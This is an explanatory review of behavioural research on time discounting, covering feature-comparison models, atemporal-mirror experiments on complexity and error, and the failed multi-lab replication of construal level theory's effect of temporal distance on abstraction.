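A delay can also be described as a series of shorter periods without changing its length, which is called *time unpacking*. In *Time Unpacking Effect on Intertemporal Decision-Making* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), 87 Chinese students chose between various sums now and 1,000 yuan either "after 6 months" or after passing through the first month, the second, and so on to the sixth. The itemised delay felt longer, at 52.5 against 47.8 on a 100-point scale. A 2016 study had found that itemising a delay also makes people discount more, but these students discounted less. They valued the delayed 1,000 yuan at 695 yuan now when the delay was itemised and 648 when it was not. For choices about paying money rather than receiving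 it, there was no significant difference. Every student saw the plain wording before the itemised one, so the result may partly reflect practice. Studies have repeatedly found that itemising a delay makes it feel longer, but its effect on choices remains unclear.

### Zeros and sequences

A question that offers $20 now or a larger sum in two weeks usually doesn't mention that each option pays nothing on the other date. When Eran Magen, Carol Dweck and James Gross stated these zeros in 2008, offering "$20 now and $0 in two weeks" or "$0 now" and the larger sum in two weeks, people became more willing to wait. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* classes this *hidden-zero effect* as a framing effect because the decision itself is unchanged.

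Magen and colleagues suggested that the zeros turn each option into a short sequence, and that people dislike sequences that get worse. In 2017, Read, Christopher Olivola and Hardisty found evidence for a simpler explanation. Across eight studies, people became more patient when reminded that taking the smaller sum means getting nothing later. Reminding them that waiting means getting nothing now had no effect, presumably because they had already thought of it. The studies also replicated the hidden-zero effect.

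However, people often prefer sequences that improve, even when they are impatient about each part. In 1993, Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked undergraduates about free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Of those who preferred the French dinner, 80 percent wanted it in one month rather than in two. When offered both dinners, a month apart, 57 percent put the Greek dinner first. If they had only added up the pleasure of each dinner, discounted for delay, the 80 percent who wanted the French dinner sooner would have put it first.

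The preference for series that improve over time is stronger for pain. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment by Gretchen Chapman in which people compared two series of headaches with the same total pain, one easing over time and one worsening. Between 82 and 92 percent preferred the easing series, for series lasting from an hour to twenty years. Someone who simply gave less weight to later pain would choose the worsening series, because it puts the worst pain last.

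Loewenstein and Prelec's model of choices between sequences, summarised in *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, starts with the total utility of the outcomes. It then adjusts that total up or down for how much the sequence improves and how evenly it spreads the good outcomes. The model therefore drops the assumption that a sequence's value is the sum of the values of its dated outcomes. *Tradeoffs Between Sequences* (Read and Scholten, 2012) proposes instead that people weigh the accumulated outcomes of two sequences against delays adjusted for the size of those outcomes.

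A leaflet that lists "strong relief" and "possible joint pain after a year" presents drug A's effects separately. A month-by-month chart of the same information shows comfort getting worse, and the headache experiment suggests that patients who see the chart would like drug A less. The chart might also make drug B more appealing, because its main advantage is the absence of later aches, which a list of effects would tend to omit.

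### Comparing features instead of valuing options

A discounter gives each option a value without looking at the other, and then picks the higher value. In Scholten and Read's *trade-off model*, people instead compare the two sums with each other and the two delays with each other. They then ask whether the extra money is worth the extra wait. In its simplest form, a person is indifferent between two gains when

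κ·(w(t₂) − w(t₁)) = v(x₂) − v(x₁)

The sums x₁ and x₂ arrive at times t₁ and t₂. The function v measures how large a sum feels, and w measures how long a delay feels. Both functions flatten out as the sum or delay grows. The number κ sets how heavily waiting counts against a sum.

Scholten and colleagues illustrate how this produces the amount and sign effects together. Suppose that a year's delay counts for 100 units, that a dollar counts for one unit in small sums and half a unit in large ones, and that losses count double. Then $100 now is as good as $200 in a year, because the extra $100 counts for 100 units. But $1,000 now is as good as only $1,200 in a year, because the extra $200 also counts for 100 units. For losses, paying $100 now is as bad as paying $150 in a year, and paying $1,000 now is as bad as paying $1,100. The implied interest rates range from about 10 to 69 percent a year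 with continuous compounding, although the delay counts for 100 units in every case.

Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, propose a version that needs only subtraction and division. It gives each pair of options a score:

score = w₀ + w₁(x₂ − x₁) + w₂(x₂ − x₁)/x̄ − w₃(t₂ − t₁) − w₄(t₂ − t₁)/t̄

Here x̄ is the average of the two sums and t̄ the average of the two delays, so the model uses both absolute and relative differences. The weights w₁ to w₄ measure how much each difference matters to the person, and w₀ can vary with the question's format. The probability of choosing the later option is σ(score), where σ is the same function that describes a noisy rater.

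In an example, Ericson and colleagues set w₀ to 0 and the other weights to 0.1. With those weights, in a choice between $60 now and $100 in 30 days, the money adds 4 + 0.05 to the score and the delay subtracts 3 + 0.2. The total is 0.85, so the person waits about 70 percent of the time. The table compares this with a hyperbolic discounter for whom each dollar has the same value.

| Choice | Hyperbolic discounting, k = 0.05 a day | Feature comparison |
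|---|---|---|
| $60 now or $100 in 30 days | 60 against 40, takes the $60 | score 0.85, waits 70% of the time |
| $60 in 60 days or $100 in 90 days | 15 against 18.2, waits | score 1.01, waits 73% of the time |
| $6 now or $10 in 30 days | 6 against 4, takes the $6 | score −2.75, waits 6% of the time |

Adding 60 days to both options makes people more patient in both models, but for different reasons. In the hyperbolic model, the discount curve flattens with delay. In the comparison model, the 30-day gap between the options shrinks from twice the average delay to two-fifths of it. Dividing the sums by ten makes no difference in the hyperbolic model, because both values fall by the same proportion. In the comparison model, the extra money falls from $40 to $4, which no longer makes up for the 30-day wait.

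A discounting model can explain the amount effect by changing how value grows with money, as Loewenstein and Prelec's did in 1992. Subadditivity is harder to explain, because changing the shape of the discount function D(t) does not account for it.

Ericson and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 online participants, who each made 25 hypothetical choices. Each person saw the choices in one of five formats, such as "$5 today or $10 in 4 weeks" or "$10 in 4 weeks or $10 minus 50% today". The researchers fitted each model to three quarters of the data, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. Three feature-comparison models, including a version of the trade-off model, predicted choices better than exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting in every format.

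Testing models on data they were not fitted to is a fair way to compare them, since a model does not score better just for having more adjustable weights. But the choices involved only hypothetical money, where both features are numbers that people can easily subtract, which they cannot do with a year of mild aches and a month of strong relief.

Scholten and Read found more direct evidence that people compare features. If people ignore differences that look small, how they depart from consistent discounting should depend on the size of the sums. In one experiment, 205 people chose between sums due in one to four weeks, either about $26 to $31 or about $510 to $590. With the large sums, 44 people accepted every short wait but refused the long wait made up of them, perhaps because one week seemed trivial beside an extra $25 or so. With the small sums, 25 people did this. Another 29 people with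 the small sums and 17 with the large ones did the reverse, refusing the short waits but accepting the long one, although that difference could be due to chance.

Scholten and colleagues also mention studies that track which information people look at, and in what order. How people compare options varies between people and between choices, but they more often compare them one feature at a time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even someone who values each option separately may glance from one price to the other.

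If people do choose this way, they have no single discount function, so critics cannot object that it is too steep. How much weight a patient gives an ache a year from now would depend on which other drug is on offer.

### Two options side by side

Showing two options together, as a pairwise judgement does, can reverse the preference found when people judge each option alone. The psychologist Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in 1996 by asking people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

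Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When people see the dictionaries side by side, they can easily judge the number of entries, so they give it more weight and the torn cover less.

Hsee's dictionary study involved no delay, but the same reasoning suggests that people will give some delayed effects more weight when they compare options side by side. A side effect that "reaches 6 percent of patients after 14 months" means little alone, but is easier to judge next to one that reaches 2 percent after 30 months. Risks, durations and sums of money should therefore gain weight in a comparison. How an ache feels is easier to imagine than these numbers are to judge without a second drug for reference, so it should lose some relative weight. A side-by-side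 format cannot help people weigh a delayed effect that neither description mentions.

The length of a delay seems to be one of the features people find hard to judge in isolation. Ebert and Prelec found that superficial changes in context strongly alter how much the delay affects people's choices. When they made people more sensitive to time, people discounted the near future less and the far future more, but their attention to money barely changed.

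Making a difference easier to see does not always improve the choice, because people usually live with only one of the options. In 2004, Hsee and Jiao Zhang let students choose between recalling a personal failure while eating a large chocolate and recalling a success while eating a small one. About two thirds chose the failure and the large chocolate. Other students were assigned one of the two tasks, and those who recalled a success with the small chocolate enjoyed themselves more. The difference in size was obvious to students comparing the chocolates but hardly mattered to those who had only one. Similarly, drug A's extra relief may look most impressive beside drug B's, but a patient will notice the aches without any comparison.

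## Is steep discounting a preference or a mistake?

A steep discount curve, which economists usually read as a measure of impatience, may instead reflect a mistake. People who take $60 now over $100 in 30 days may have trouble working out what the later $100 is worth to them, and settle on a figure that depends too little on the length of the wait. They would then treat a week and a year as more alike than they are, and so seem very impatient about the week and fairly patient about the year. This would produce the hyperbolic pattern even in people with no special desire to have things soon.

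There is some reason to respect steep discounting if it reflects what people want, but if people discount steeply because they find the question difficult, they would presumably welcome help answering it.

### Shrinking a payment instead of delaying it

One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the arithmetic of discounting but remove the wait. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) does this with *atemporal mirrors*. A participant values "$50 shrunk 12 times" instead of $50 in 12 months. Each shrinking removes 4 percent of what is left, and the experimenters pay the result at once. The correct value is 50 × 0.96^12, or about $30.64, whatever the participant thinks about waiting, so any other answer is a mistake by the known-payoff test.

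In the experiment, 500 online participants valued 18 delayed payments and the 18 matching mirrors, with half of them starting with the mirrors. The longest delay was seven years, and each mirror shrank the payment once for every month of delay. For each problem, participants chose between the delayed or shrunken payment and each amount in a falling list, and the row where they switched gave their valuation. The delayed payments were hypothetical, but participants had a one-in-five chance of a real bonus that could depend on a mirror choice.

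Someone who values mirrors correctly will show a discount rate of 39 percent per 12 shrinkings, however many there are. The participants instead undervalued payments shrunk a few times and overvalued payments shrunk many times. Their annual discount rate fell by 5.8 percentage points for each extra year of delay, and the equivalent rate for mirrors fell by 5.1 points for each extra 12 shrinkings. The hyperbolic pattern was therefore almost 90 percent as strong without any waiting. The comparison used only the task each person did first, so practice on one task could not have affected the other.

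*Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber, 2022) describes how such a pattern could arise. When people are unsure of an answer, they move towards some default, perhaps the middle of the range. The table shows how a person would value $50 if their answer moved a fifth of the way from the correct one towards $25.

| | Shrunk once | Shrunk 12 times | Shrunk 84 times |
|---|---|---|---|
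| Correct value | $48.00 | $30.64 | $1.62 |
| Value after drifting towards $25 | $43.40 | $29.51 | $6.30 |
| Implied discount rate per 12 shrinkings | 82% | 41% | 26% |

The same habit produces all three answers, yet the discount rate appears to fall by more than two-thirds.

Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic function to the mirror answers and recovered the true δ of 0.96, but they also found a β of 0.85. Economists would normally take that β as strong evidence of present bias if the payments were delayed, but every mirror pays immediately. Subadditivity was also at least as strong with mirrors as with delays.

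People who put a low value on a delayed payment also tended to put a low value on its mirror. The correlation was 0.34 after the researchers controlled for differences between the problems, which leaves about 88 percent of the variation in how people value delayed payments unexplained. Some of that is noise, since when people answer identical questions about delayed money months apart, their two sets of answers correlate only about this strongly. But the correlation could also come from a habit of filling in both kinds of list the same way, such as switching near the middle, and that habit might have little influence on choices outside such experiments.

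### Are the participants just confused?

The method comes from *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024), which compared lotteries with riskless "mirrors". For example, the mirror of a 10 percent chance of $25 was a certain payment of 10 percent of $25. People made similar errors with both, which Oprea took as evidence that the difficulty of the task causes much of the odd behaviour usually attributed to risk attitudes.

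In 2025, a reanalysis on the research-methods blog Data Colada found that 75 percent of Oprea's participants made errors on the comprehension questions. The typical participant without errors valued the mirrors correctly but valued the lotteries in the usual distorted way. The others may have answered partly at random. On a scale with fixed ends, random answers are on average too high for things worth little and too low for things worth a lot, which looks like the pattern Oprea found. Oprea replied that the critics were refuting claims he had not made, and that his argument did not depend on those claims.

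The reanalysis did not cover the mirrors for delay, but their lists also have fixed ends. A list for $50 runs from $50 down to $2. After one shrinking the correct value is $48, so participants can err much further downwards than upwards. After 84 shrinkings the correct value is below the bottom row, so every error is upwards. But careless answers are probably not the whole explanation. When participants saw the same mirror list twice and gave the same answers, their discount rates still fell by 2.6 points per 12 shrinkings, compared with 5.7 points when their answers differed.

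*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) contains a further test. In its model, answers drift towards the middle of whatever scale people are using. If people had to state a delay instead of a sum, for example how long a wait would make $50 as good as $30 now, the model predicts that the hyperbolic pattern would reverse. A stable preference should not depend on whether people state a sum or a delay. The model also implies that valuation tasks exaggerate the hyperbolic pattern relative to direct choices, because a direct choice has no scale to drift along and random answers push the result towards an even split.

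### Doubt and difficulty

Enke and colleagues also looked for signs of error in ordinary choices about delay. They asked another 645 people to value 12 hypothetical delayed payments and, after each one, to say how certain they were that it was worth that much to them. *Cognitive uncertainty* is 100 percent minus this stated certainty.

People expressed some doubt about 75 percent of their decisions, and when they saw the same problem twice, they changed their answer 60 percent of the time. The implied annual discount rate was 4.5 times as high for delays of about a month as for delays of seven years when people had some doubt, but only twice as high when they had none. In another experiment, 500 people had a chance to receive real vouchers for restaurant food, each valid for seven days, and there was the same link between doubt and hyperbolic discounting.

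In decisions made without doubt or inconsistency, the discount rate fell with delay only a tenth as steeply as in other decisions. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90 percent of the decline, which is a lot to infer from a correlation. Someone who applies the interest rate on their savings would be confident and consistent and would discount exponentially, however they felt about waiting. But stable differences between people cannot fully explain the correlation, because the same person also discounted more hyperbolically in decisions they were less sure about.

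A third experiment made the questions harder. Some of its 302 participants saw $40 written as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", and others saw the dates written as similar puzzles. Everyone had 25 seconds per list. Average doubt rose from 21.7 to 35.2 percent, and discount rates fell about 28 percent more steeply with delay than in the plain version. Difficulty can therefore cause the pattern, but the experiment can't show how difficult people find "$40 in a year" without a puzzle or a time limit.

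Participants who doubted their answers also seem less attached to them. When Enke and Graeber offered people advice from professional economists, those who had expressed doubt were twice as likely to change their decisions to follow it. Some may only have been deferring to experts, but people with a firm preference would have had little reason to defer.

### Moving both payments back

Present bias and insensitivity to delay both make people discount steeply over short waits, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the shape of a discount curve. They can separate the two by adding the same delay, called a *front-end delay*, to both payments. Suppose that people say what sum now is as good as $50 in six months, and then what sum in six months is as good as $50 in 12 months. Someone who misjudges a six-month wait should make the same error in both answers, so comparing them cancels the error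 and leaves only the effect of the immediate payment.

In the experiments by Enke and colleagues, moving both payments back by four or six months lowered the implied annual discount rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. This effect was modest and unrelated to how much doubt people expressed. In the mirrors, adding the same number of shrinkings to both options raised the rate by 3.8 points, so the errors people make there cannot explain the effect and may hide part of it. The effect also disappeared when the payments or dates were presented as puzzles. Using a front-end delay therefore avoids mistaking confusion for present bias, but may miss present bias in people who are confused.

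These results help to explain why discount curves are so steep at short delays even though direct tests find so little present bias. They are also consistent with the curves looking much the same when the earlier payment was a month away, which present bias cannot explain because no reward was immediate.

### Poor foresight in patient people

Delayed outcomes may be hard to value because people cannot foresee them clearly. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", and *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) models this idea. In the model, a person cares equally about all dates but has to imagine how good or bad a later outcome will be. The resulting estimates are right on average but noisy, and the variance of the noise, σ_ε²·t, grows with the delay t.

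The person also knows what outcomes of this kind are usually like. Their values have an average of μ and a variance of σ_u². Someone who combines this knowledge with the noisy picture in the statistically best way will, on average, estimate an outcome with true value u as

μ + D(t)·(u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ_ε²/σ_u²

If μ is 0, the estimate is D(t)·u, which is the psychologists' hyperbola with α in place of k. An observer who knew the true value would conclude that the person was discounting it.

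With α = 0.05 a month, a patient who will lose 8 points of comfort to an ache in 12 months expects to lose only 8/1.6 = 5 points. This matches the patient described earlier, who does not discount at all but chooses drug A because they underestimate the ache. The low weight on the future is a forecast error, even though the patient has made the best use of poor information about the future.

Gabaix and Laibson compare this to a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it would do 4 points of harm and swerving would do 2. Most potholes do about 1 point of harm, and the driver sees this one so poorly that D, the weight given to what the driver sees, is only 0.1. The average estimate of the harm is therefore 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 points. That is less than the harm from swerving, so the driver keeps going and hits the pothole. Nobody would say that the driver cared less about the harm because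 it was in the future.

The model differs from discounting when μ is not 0. If holidays are usually excellent, a mediocre one should look better from a year away, because the estimate moves towards the value of an average holiday rather than towards zero.

It also makes a different prediction about commitment. In the model, preferences reverse because people see an outcome more clearly as it approaches, so they should not want to restrict their choices beforehand. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) proposes a similar test, which takes a desire for commitment as evidence of bias and a desire for flexibility as evidence of uncertainty. Gabaix and Laibson note that people rarely pay for commitment. But poor foresight alone does not explain why the Berkeley students who showed present bias were more likely than the others to accept commitment when it was free.

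The model may also explain some animal behaviour that looks like impatience. Gabaix and Laibson cite a 2015 study by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden, in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10 percent per second in an abstract task on a screen. The same monkeys barely discounted when they faced similar delays in a task that resembled foraging. The pigeons that always took the smaller portion of grain may have had trouble with the task as well as with waiting.

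### Effort and felt duration

People can often picture an outcome more clearly if they try harder. Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, add this to the noisy-foresight model by assuming that precision takes mental effort and that people make more effort when the reward is larger. The discount parameter is then k = 1/(b·A), where A is the size of the reward and b measures how strongly effort responds to it. A person with a k of 0.05 a day for $60 would have a k of 0.005 a day for $600. This produces the amount effect without any change in how much the person cares about the future.

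The model also predicts that people will be less consistent about small rewards, because they think about them less carefully. Gershman and Bhui found this in earlier data from 1,382 people. Those who had to justify their answers discounted less and varied less, and the difference was largest for small sums. The model predicted the choices of another 1,284 people better than several hyperbolic models and the quasi-hyperbolic one. The result was less clear in their own experiment with 221 people, where a flexible hyperbolic model did better.

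Another possibility is that people value the outcome correctly but misperceive the wait. Suppose that a delay of t days feels like ln(1 + at)/a days, where a sets how strongly long delays shrink. With a = 0.05, 30 days feel like 18 and 90 days feel like 34, so tripling the delay does not even double its felt length. If the person discounts exponentially at rate r per felt day, the weight on an outcome is

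e^(−r·ln(1 + at)/a) = (1 + at)^(−r/a)

which is exactly 1/(1 + at) when r equals a. A constant discount rate in felt time thus looks hyperbolic in calendar time.

Gal Zauberman and colleagues tested this by asking people how long various delays felt. They report in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting* (2009) that felt duration responded too little to actual duration, and that people's discount rates were roughly constant when measured against felt duration. But such ratings can be hard to interpret, because people decide for themselves what counts as "very long". Comparing ratings from different groups can be badly misleading. Bröder and Krauß report in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting* (2026) that one group rated 3 hours and 50 minutes as longer than another group rated two and a half days.

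Bröder and Krauß avoided ratings by asking people which of two periods was shorter, such as "21 days" or "January 29". In the first experiment, periods given as dates seemed about 17 percent shorter than they were. In a better-designed second one, they seemed 7 percent shorter. This may partly explain why people discount less when they see dates. The experiments don't show whether long delays feel compressed relative to short ones, as they would have to for the theory to hold.

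None of the three theories easily explains how people choose in atemporal mirrors, because these tasks contain no future to imagine and no duration to perceive. Enke and colleagues suggest that people have a more general difficulty combining several pieces of information into one value. But $50 is unusually easy to picture, and poor foresight could matter much more when the outcome is harder to imagine, such as aching joints for a patient who has never had them.

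### Only the present is certain

A rival explanation starts from the real risk that a delayed payment never arrives. If people weighted outcomes by their probability, a constant risk of non-payment would produce only exponential discounting. But in choices between lotteries, people often give extra weight to certain outcomes, which is known as the *certainty effect*. Andreoni and Sprenger note that departures from the standard theory of risk tend to appear when people compare a certain outcome with an uncertain one. In *Strotz Meets Allais* (2008), Halevy argued that immediate outcomes get the same extra weight because only they are certain.

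Suppose a payment has a 1 percent chance of falling through each month, and a person marks down anything uncertain by a further tenth. An immediate payment then has a weight of 1, and a payment in t months has a weight of 0.9 × 0.99^t. This is the quasi-hyperbolic function with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.99, although the person has no special preference for the present.

The account fits the experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, in which most people's preference for the immediate florins disappeared once both payments were uncertain. The mathematical link is weaker than Halevy first claimed. A reply and corrigendum to *Strotz meets Allais* shows that falling impatience does not always imply a certainty effect, though it does if the pattern of impatience does not depend on the scale used for time. *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* (Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito, 2019) then set out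 exactly how the certainty effect and present bias are related.

Risk of this kind is different from the uncertainty in the noisy-foresight models. Gershman and Bhui point out that the uncertainty in their model is internal and would exist even if the reward were guaranteed. Enke and colleagues tried to remove external risk. They told participants to assume that hypothetical payments carried no risk, and they put food vouchers into people's accounts within ten hours, even if the vouchers only became valid months later. Discounting was still hyperbolic in both cases. People may not fully believe such assurances, but mirrors carry no risk and produce much the same curve.

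Risk may better explain the small effect of moving both payments back, which difficulty does not explain. But the effect was about as large for the vouchers as for hypothetical money. Any remaining distrust would therefore have to be about something other than delivery, such as whether people would be free to use the voucher that week.

### What mistakes leave unexplained

Errors explain the shape of the discount curve better than they explain why people discount at all. Even when people had no doubt about their decisions over hypothetical money, the estimated δ was 0.973 a month and β was 0.87. That δ alone amounts to discounting by 28 percent a year. This may partly reflect a preference for having things sooner and partly reflect interest, debts or plans for the money, but these experiments cannot separate those explanations.

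Choices about work are harder to attribute to this kind of error. In the transcription experiments, people put off immediate work even though the interval between the two work dates stayed the same, so insensitivity to the length of a delay cannot explain why they did so.

Enke and colleagues suspect that difficulty also distorts choices about consumption, because these choices require people to combine just as much information. The evidence from food vouchers offers some support, but this is hard to test with mirrors when the outcome isn't money. To build a mirror, the experimenter has to know what the outcome is worth before shrinking it, and nobody can assign that value to a patient's ache.

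## Are distant outcomes pictured more abstractly?

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, people see a distant outcome as a blurred version of a near one. Trope and Liberman (2003), in *Temporal Construal*, proposed that distance also changes which aspects of an event people notice. According to their *construal level theory*, people think about distant events mainly in terms of purposes, and about near events more in terms of practical details. Someone moving house next year might think of the move as a fresh start, but the day before it they would think more about boxes and a van. Under the theory, people also think more abstractly about events that are far away in space, happen to people unlike themselves, or are unlikely to happen.

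Trope and Liberman think the habit of picturing distant events abstractly starts out as a sensible one. The details of an event usually become known only as it approaches, and people can often postpone their decisions until then, so it makes sense to think first about its general purpose. But Trope and Liberman suggest that the habit persists even when people already know the details and cannot change the decision later, and it would distort their judgement only in those cases.

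### What the theory predicts about preferences

If people think of distant events in terms of purposes, an option with an attractive purpose and awkward details should look better from far away. Psychologists call the value of the end result *desirability* and the ease of reaching it *feasibility*. The theory predicts that desirability counts for more when the event is distant and feasibility counts for more when it is near. A simple way to write this is as a weighted average:

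U = w(t)·H + (1 − w(t))·L

H is how good the option is in terms of its purpose, L is how good its practical details are, and w(t) is the weight on H, which starts above 0 and rises towards 1 as the delay t grows.

Suppose the patient with back pain can join an exercise class or take a pill. The class relieves most of the pain but meets across town at seven in the morning, so it scores 10 for its purpose and 2 for its details. The pill relieves less pain but is easy to take, so it scores 6 and 9. If treatment starts tomorrow and w, the weight on purpose, is 0.4, the class is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 and the pill is worth 7.8, so the patient prefers the pill. If treatment starts next year and w is 0.8, the class is worth 8.4 and the pill 6.6, so the patient prefers the class. The preference changes when w passes about 0.64.

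If the relief and the early mornings come in the same months, discounting by delay reduces the value of both by the same proportion, so it cannot explain this reversal. The two accounts can make opposite predictions. Present bias can make a patient switch from drug A to drug B when treatment is postponed by a month. But if the patient sees relief as the purpose of treatment and the aching joints as a side issue, construal level theory predicts that postponing it makes drug A more attractive.

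A reversal of this kind doesn't show which judgement is wrong. The person may have overlooked the early mornings when signing up for the class a year ahead, or may be giving them too much weight when backing out the night before.

### The original test

Liberman and Trope first tested the theory in 1998. They asked people to imagine doing various activities either tomorrow or next year, and to describe them. Those who imagined reading a science fiction book next year were more likely to describe it as something like "broadening my horizons", and those who imagined reading it tomorrow as something like "flipping pages".

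In the second part of the study, participants chose between ready-made descriptions from the *Behavior Identification Form*, a questionnaire that Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989 to measure lasting differences between people. It lists 25 activities, each with one description of how a person does it and one of why. For "locking a door", the options are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of "why" descriptions they choose. Liberman and Trope used 19 of the activities and added "tomorrow" or "next year" to each.

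The "next year" group scored 0.92 standard deviations higher (d = 0.92). This is a large effect, but the study had only 32 participants, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.66.

Further experiments seemed to confirm the idea. For example, people sorted 38 objects for a camping trip, such as a tent and a toothbrush, into fewer groups when the trip was months away than when it was next weekend. In another experiment, people expected a good day to be better, and a bad day to be worse, when it was a year away than when it was the next day. Trope and Liberman infer that people picture a distant day as a typical good or bad day, without the mixture of events that real days contain.

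### Pooling the published studies

By 2015, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues had combined 310 estimates from 125 studies of how distance affects abstraction. They found a medium-sized effect, which was about 0.50 for distance in time. They also combined 426 estimates of effects on other judgements and behaviour, and again found a medium-sized effect.

However, they found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (2021), Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood consider the 2015 figure likely to be too high, although Ledgerwood had helped produce it. In 2024, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with newer methods of correcting for the bias and estimated that the effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. They also found far more positive results in the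 literature than studies of that size should produce.

Such corrections depend on assumptions about which results went unpublished, and Sánchez and colleagues warn that small changes in these assumptions can greatly change the result. But the studies that used the Behavior Identification Form suggest something similar without any correction. Four early studies, none with more than 68 participants, found effects between 0.54 and 0.88 for various kinds of distance. An unpublished 2009 study by Yoav Bar-Anan, with 897 participants, found an effect of −0.18 for time, meaning people thought slightly less abstractly about the distant future.

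### The 2026 replication

In 2026, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, by Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, reported a much larger test, with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Reviewers had examined the plan before data collection began. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance, and to its near or distant version.

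All four experiments used the Behavior Identification Form. The researchers considered four other measures of abstraction, but in computerised trials only the form's scores changed as expected when people were told directly to think abstractly or concretely. The experiments on time and place repeated published studies. The researchers found no suitable studies to repeat for the other two kinds of distance, so they adapted the same design.

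| Kind of distance | Near or distant version | Original effect (d) | Effect in 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Place | Having moved to a home nearby or in a faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | Imagining a person like or unlike oneself | – | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | A 95 or 5 percent chance that a friend will move house and need help | – | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

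The effect of time was in the predicted direction but only 9 percent as large as the original. On average, people chose 9.41 of the 19 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the "next year" group would outscore one from the "tomorrow" group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the original effect. People thought more abstractly about next year for five of the 19 activities and less abstractly for another five.

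Some critics had expected this result. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a blog post by a sceptic of the literature, found no credible evidence for the theory in the published studies and predicted that the replication would find none either. The null result for likelihood also matched earlier work by Calderon and three co-authors (2020), who repeated two studies of likelihood with several times as many participants and found no effect in either.

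An experiment would need 4,927 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. The median earlier study had 70. If the true effect is this small, most of the earlier positive results must have come from chance, selective reporting or some feature of those studies that the replication lacked.

The result for social distance was the largest of the four, and it contradicted the theory. People described the activities of someone like themselves more abstractly than those of someone unlike themselves, probably because the abstract descriptions on the form also tend to be more flattering. For example, "resisting temptation" can be described as either "saying 'no'" or "showing moral courage". Calderon and colleagues had other people compare the descriptions, and these raters judged the abstract ones more positive by 0.75 standard deviations. Participants seem to have chosen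 more flattering descriptions for people like themselves. After the researchers controlled for this, the effect of social distance was 0.006.

The flattering wording may also have hidden part of the effect of time. When the two descriptions of an activity were equally positive, the estimated effect was 0.12, still only about an eighth of the original effect.

### The case for the defence

A published commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the failure to how the researchers ran the replication. It argues that many participants were inattentive or answering in a non-native language, and that some translations changed the meaning of the materials. It also argues that the instructions about distance were confusing, weak or confounded with positive wording, and that the researchers never properly checked whether they worked. It reports a reanalysis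 of some of the data and a new experiment, both showing an effect of time on abstraction.

Inattention was a problem in the experiment on time, where 21.5 percent of participants could not say afterwards when the activities were supposed to take place. When Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the estimate stayed at 0.08, but the confidence interval now just included zero. People who pass a single memory question may still have paid little attention to the date while filling in the form.

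The translations are harder to judge. Laboratories used 15 languages, and independent translators checked each version by translating it back into the original language. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on language or country, and results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance. If bad translations had hidden a large effect, it should still have appeared in at least some countries. This comparison cannot rule out problems with participants who answered in a second language, because every country may have had such participants.

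The researchers checked whether "next year" feels more distant than "tomorrow", and people rated it as more distant by about one standard deviation. But each participant rated the wording of an experiment they had not taken part in. The ratings therefore show that the phrases differ in meaning, but not that anyone kept the date in mind while choosing between descriptions.

However, the experiment on time used almost the same wording as the 1998 study. If that wording was too weak in 2026, it is unclear why it worked so well on the original 32 participants. They may have thought harder about the date because they had first described seven activities in their own words, a step the replication left out.

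An experiment by Sánchez and colleagues gives the defenders some support. They asked students at the University of California, Davis, to select the date one day or one year ahead, then spend a minute imagining their life on that date before filling in the form. Excluding anyone who entered the wrong date or later misremembered the time frame left 485 students. Those who had imagined their life a year ahead chose 13.9 of the 25 abstract descriptions on average, compared with 12.6 for those who had imagined the next day. The effect size was 0.28, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.46. The researchers had fixed their analysis in advance, but they had also designed the procedure to bring out the effect after pilot studies gave inconsistent results.

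*A case study for optimizing research paradigms* also reports an effect of time. Each participant thought about both the near and the distant future. This design removes the differences between people that make a small effect hard to see, but it could also help participants guess what the researchers expect.

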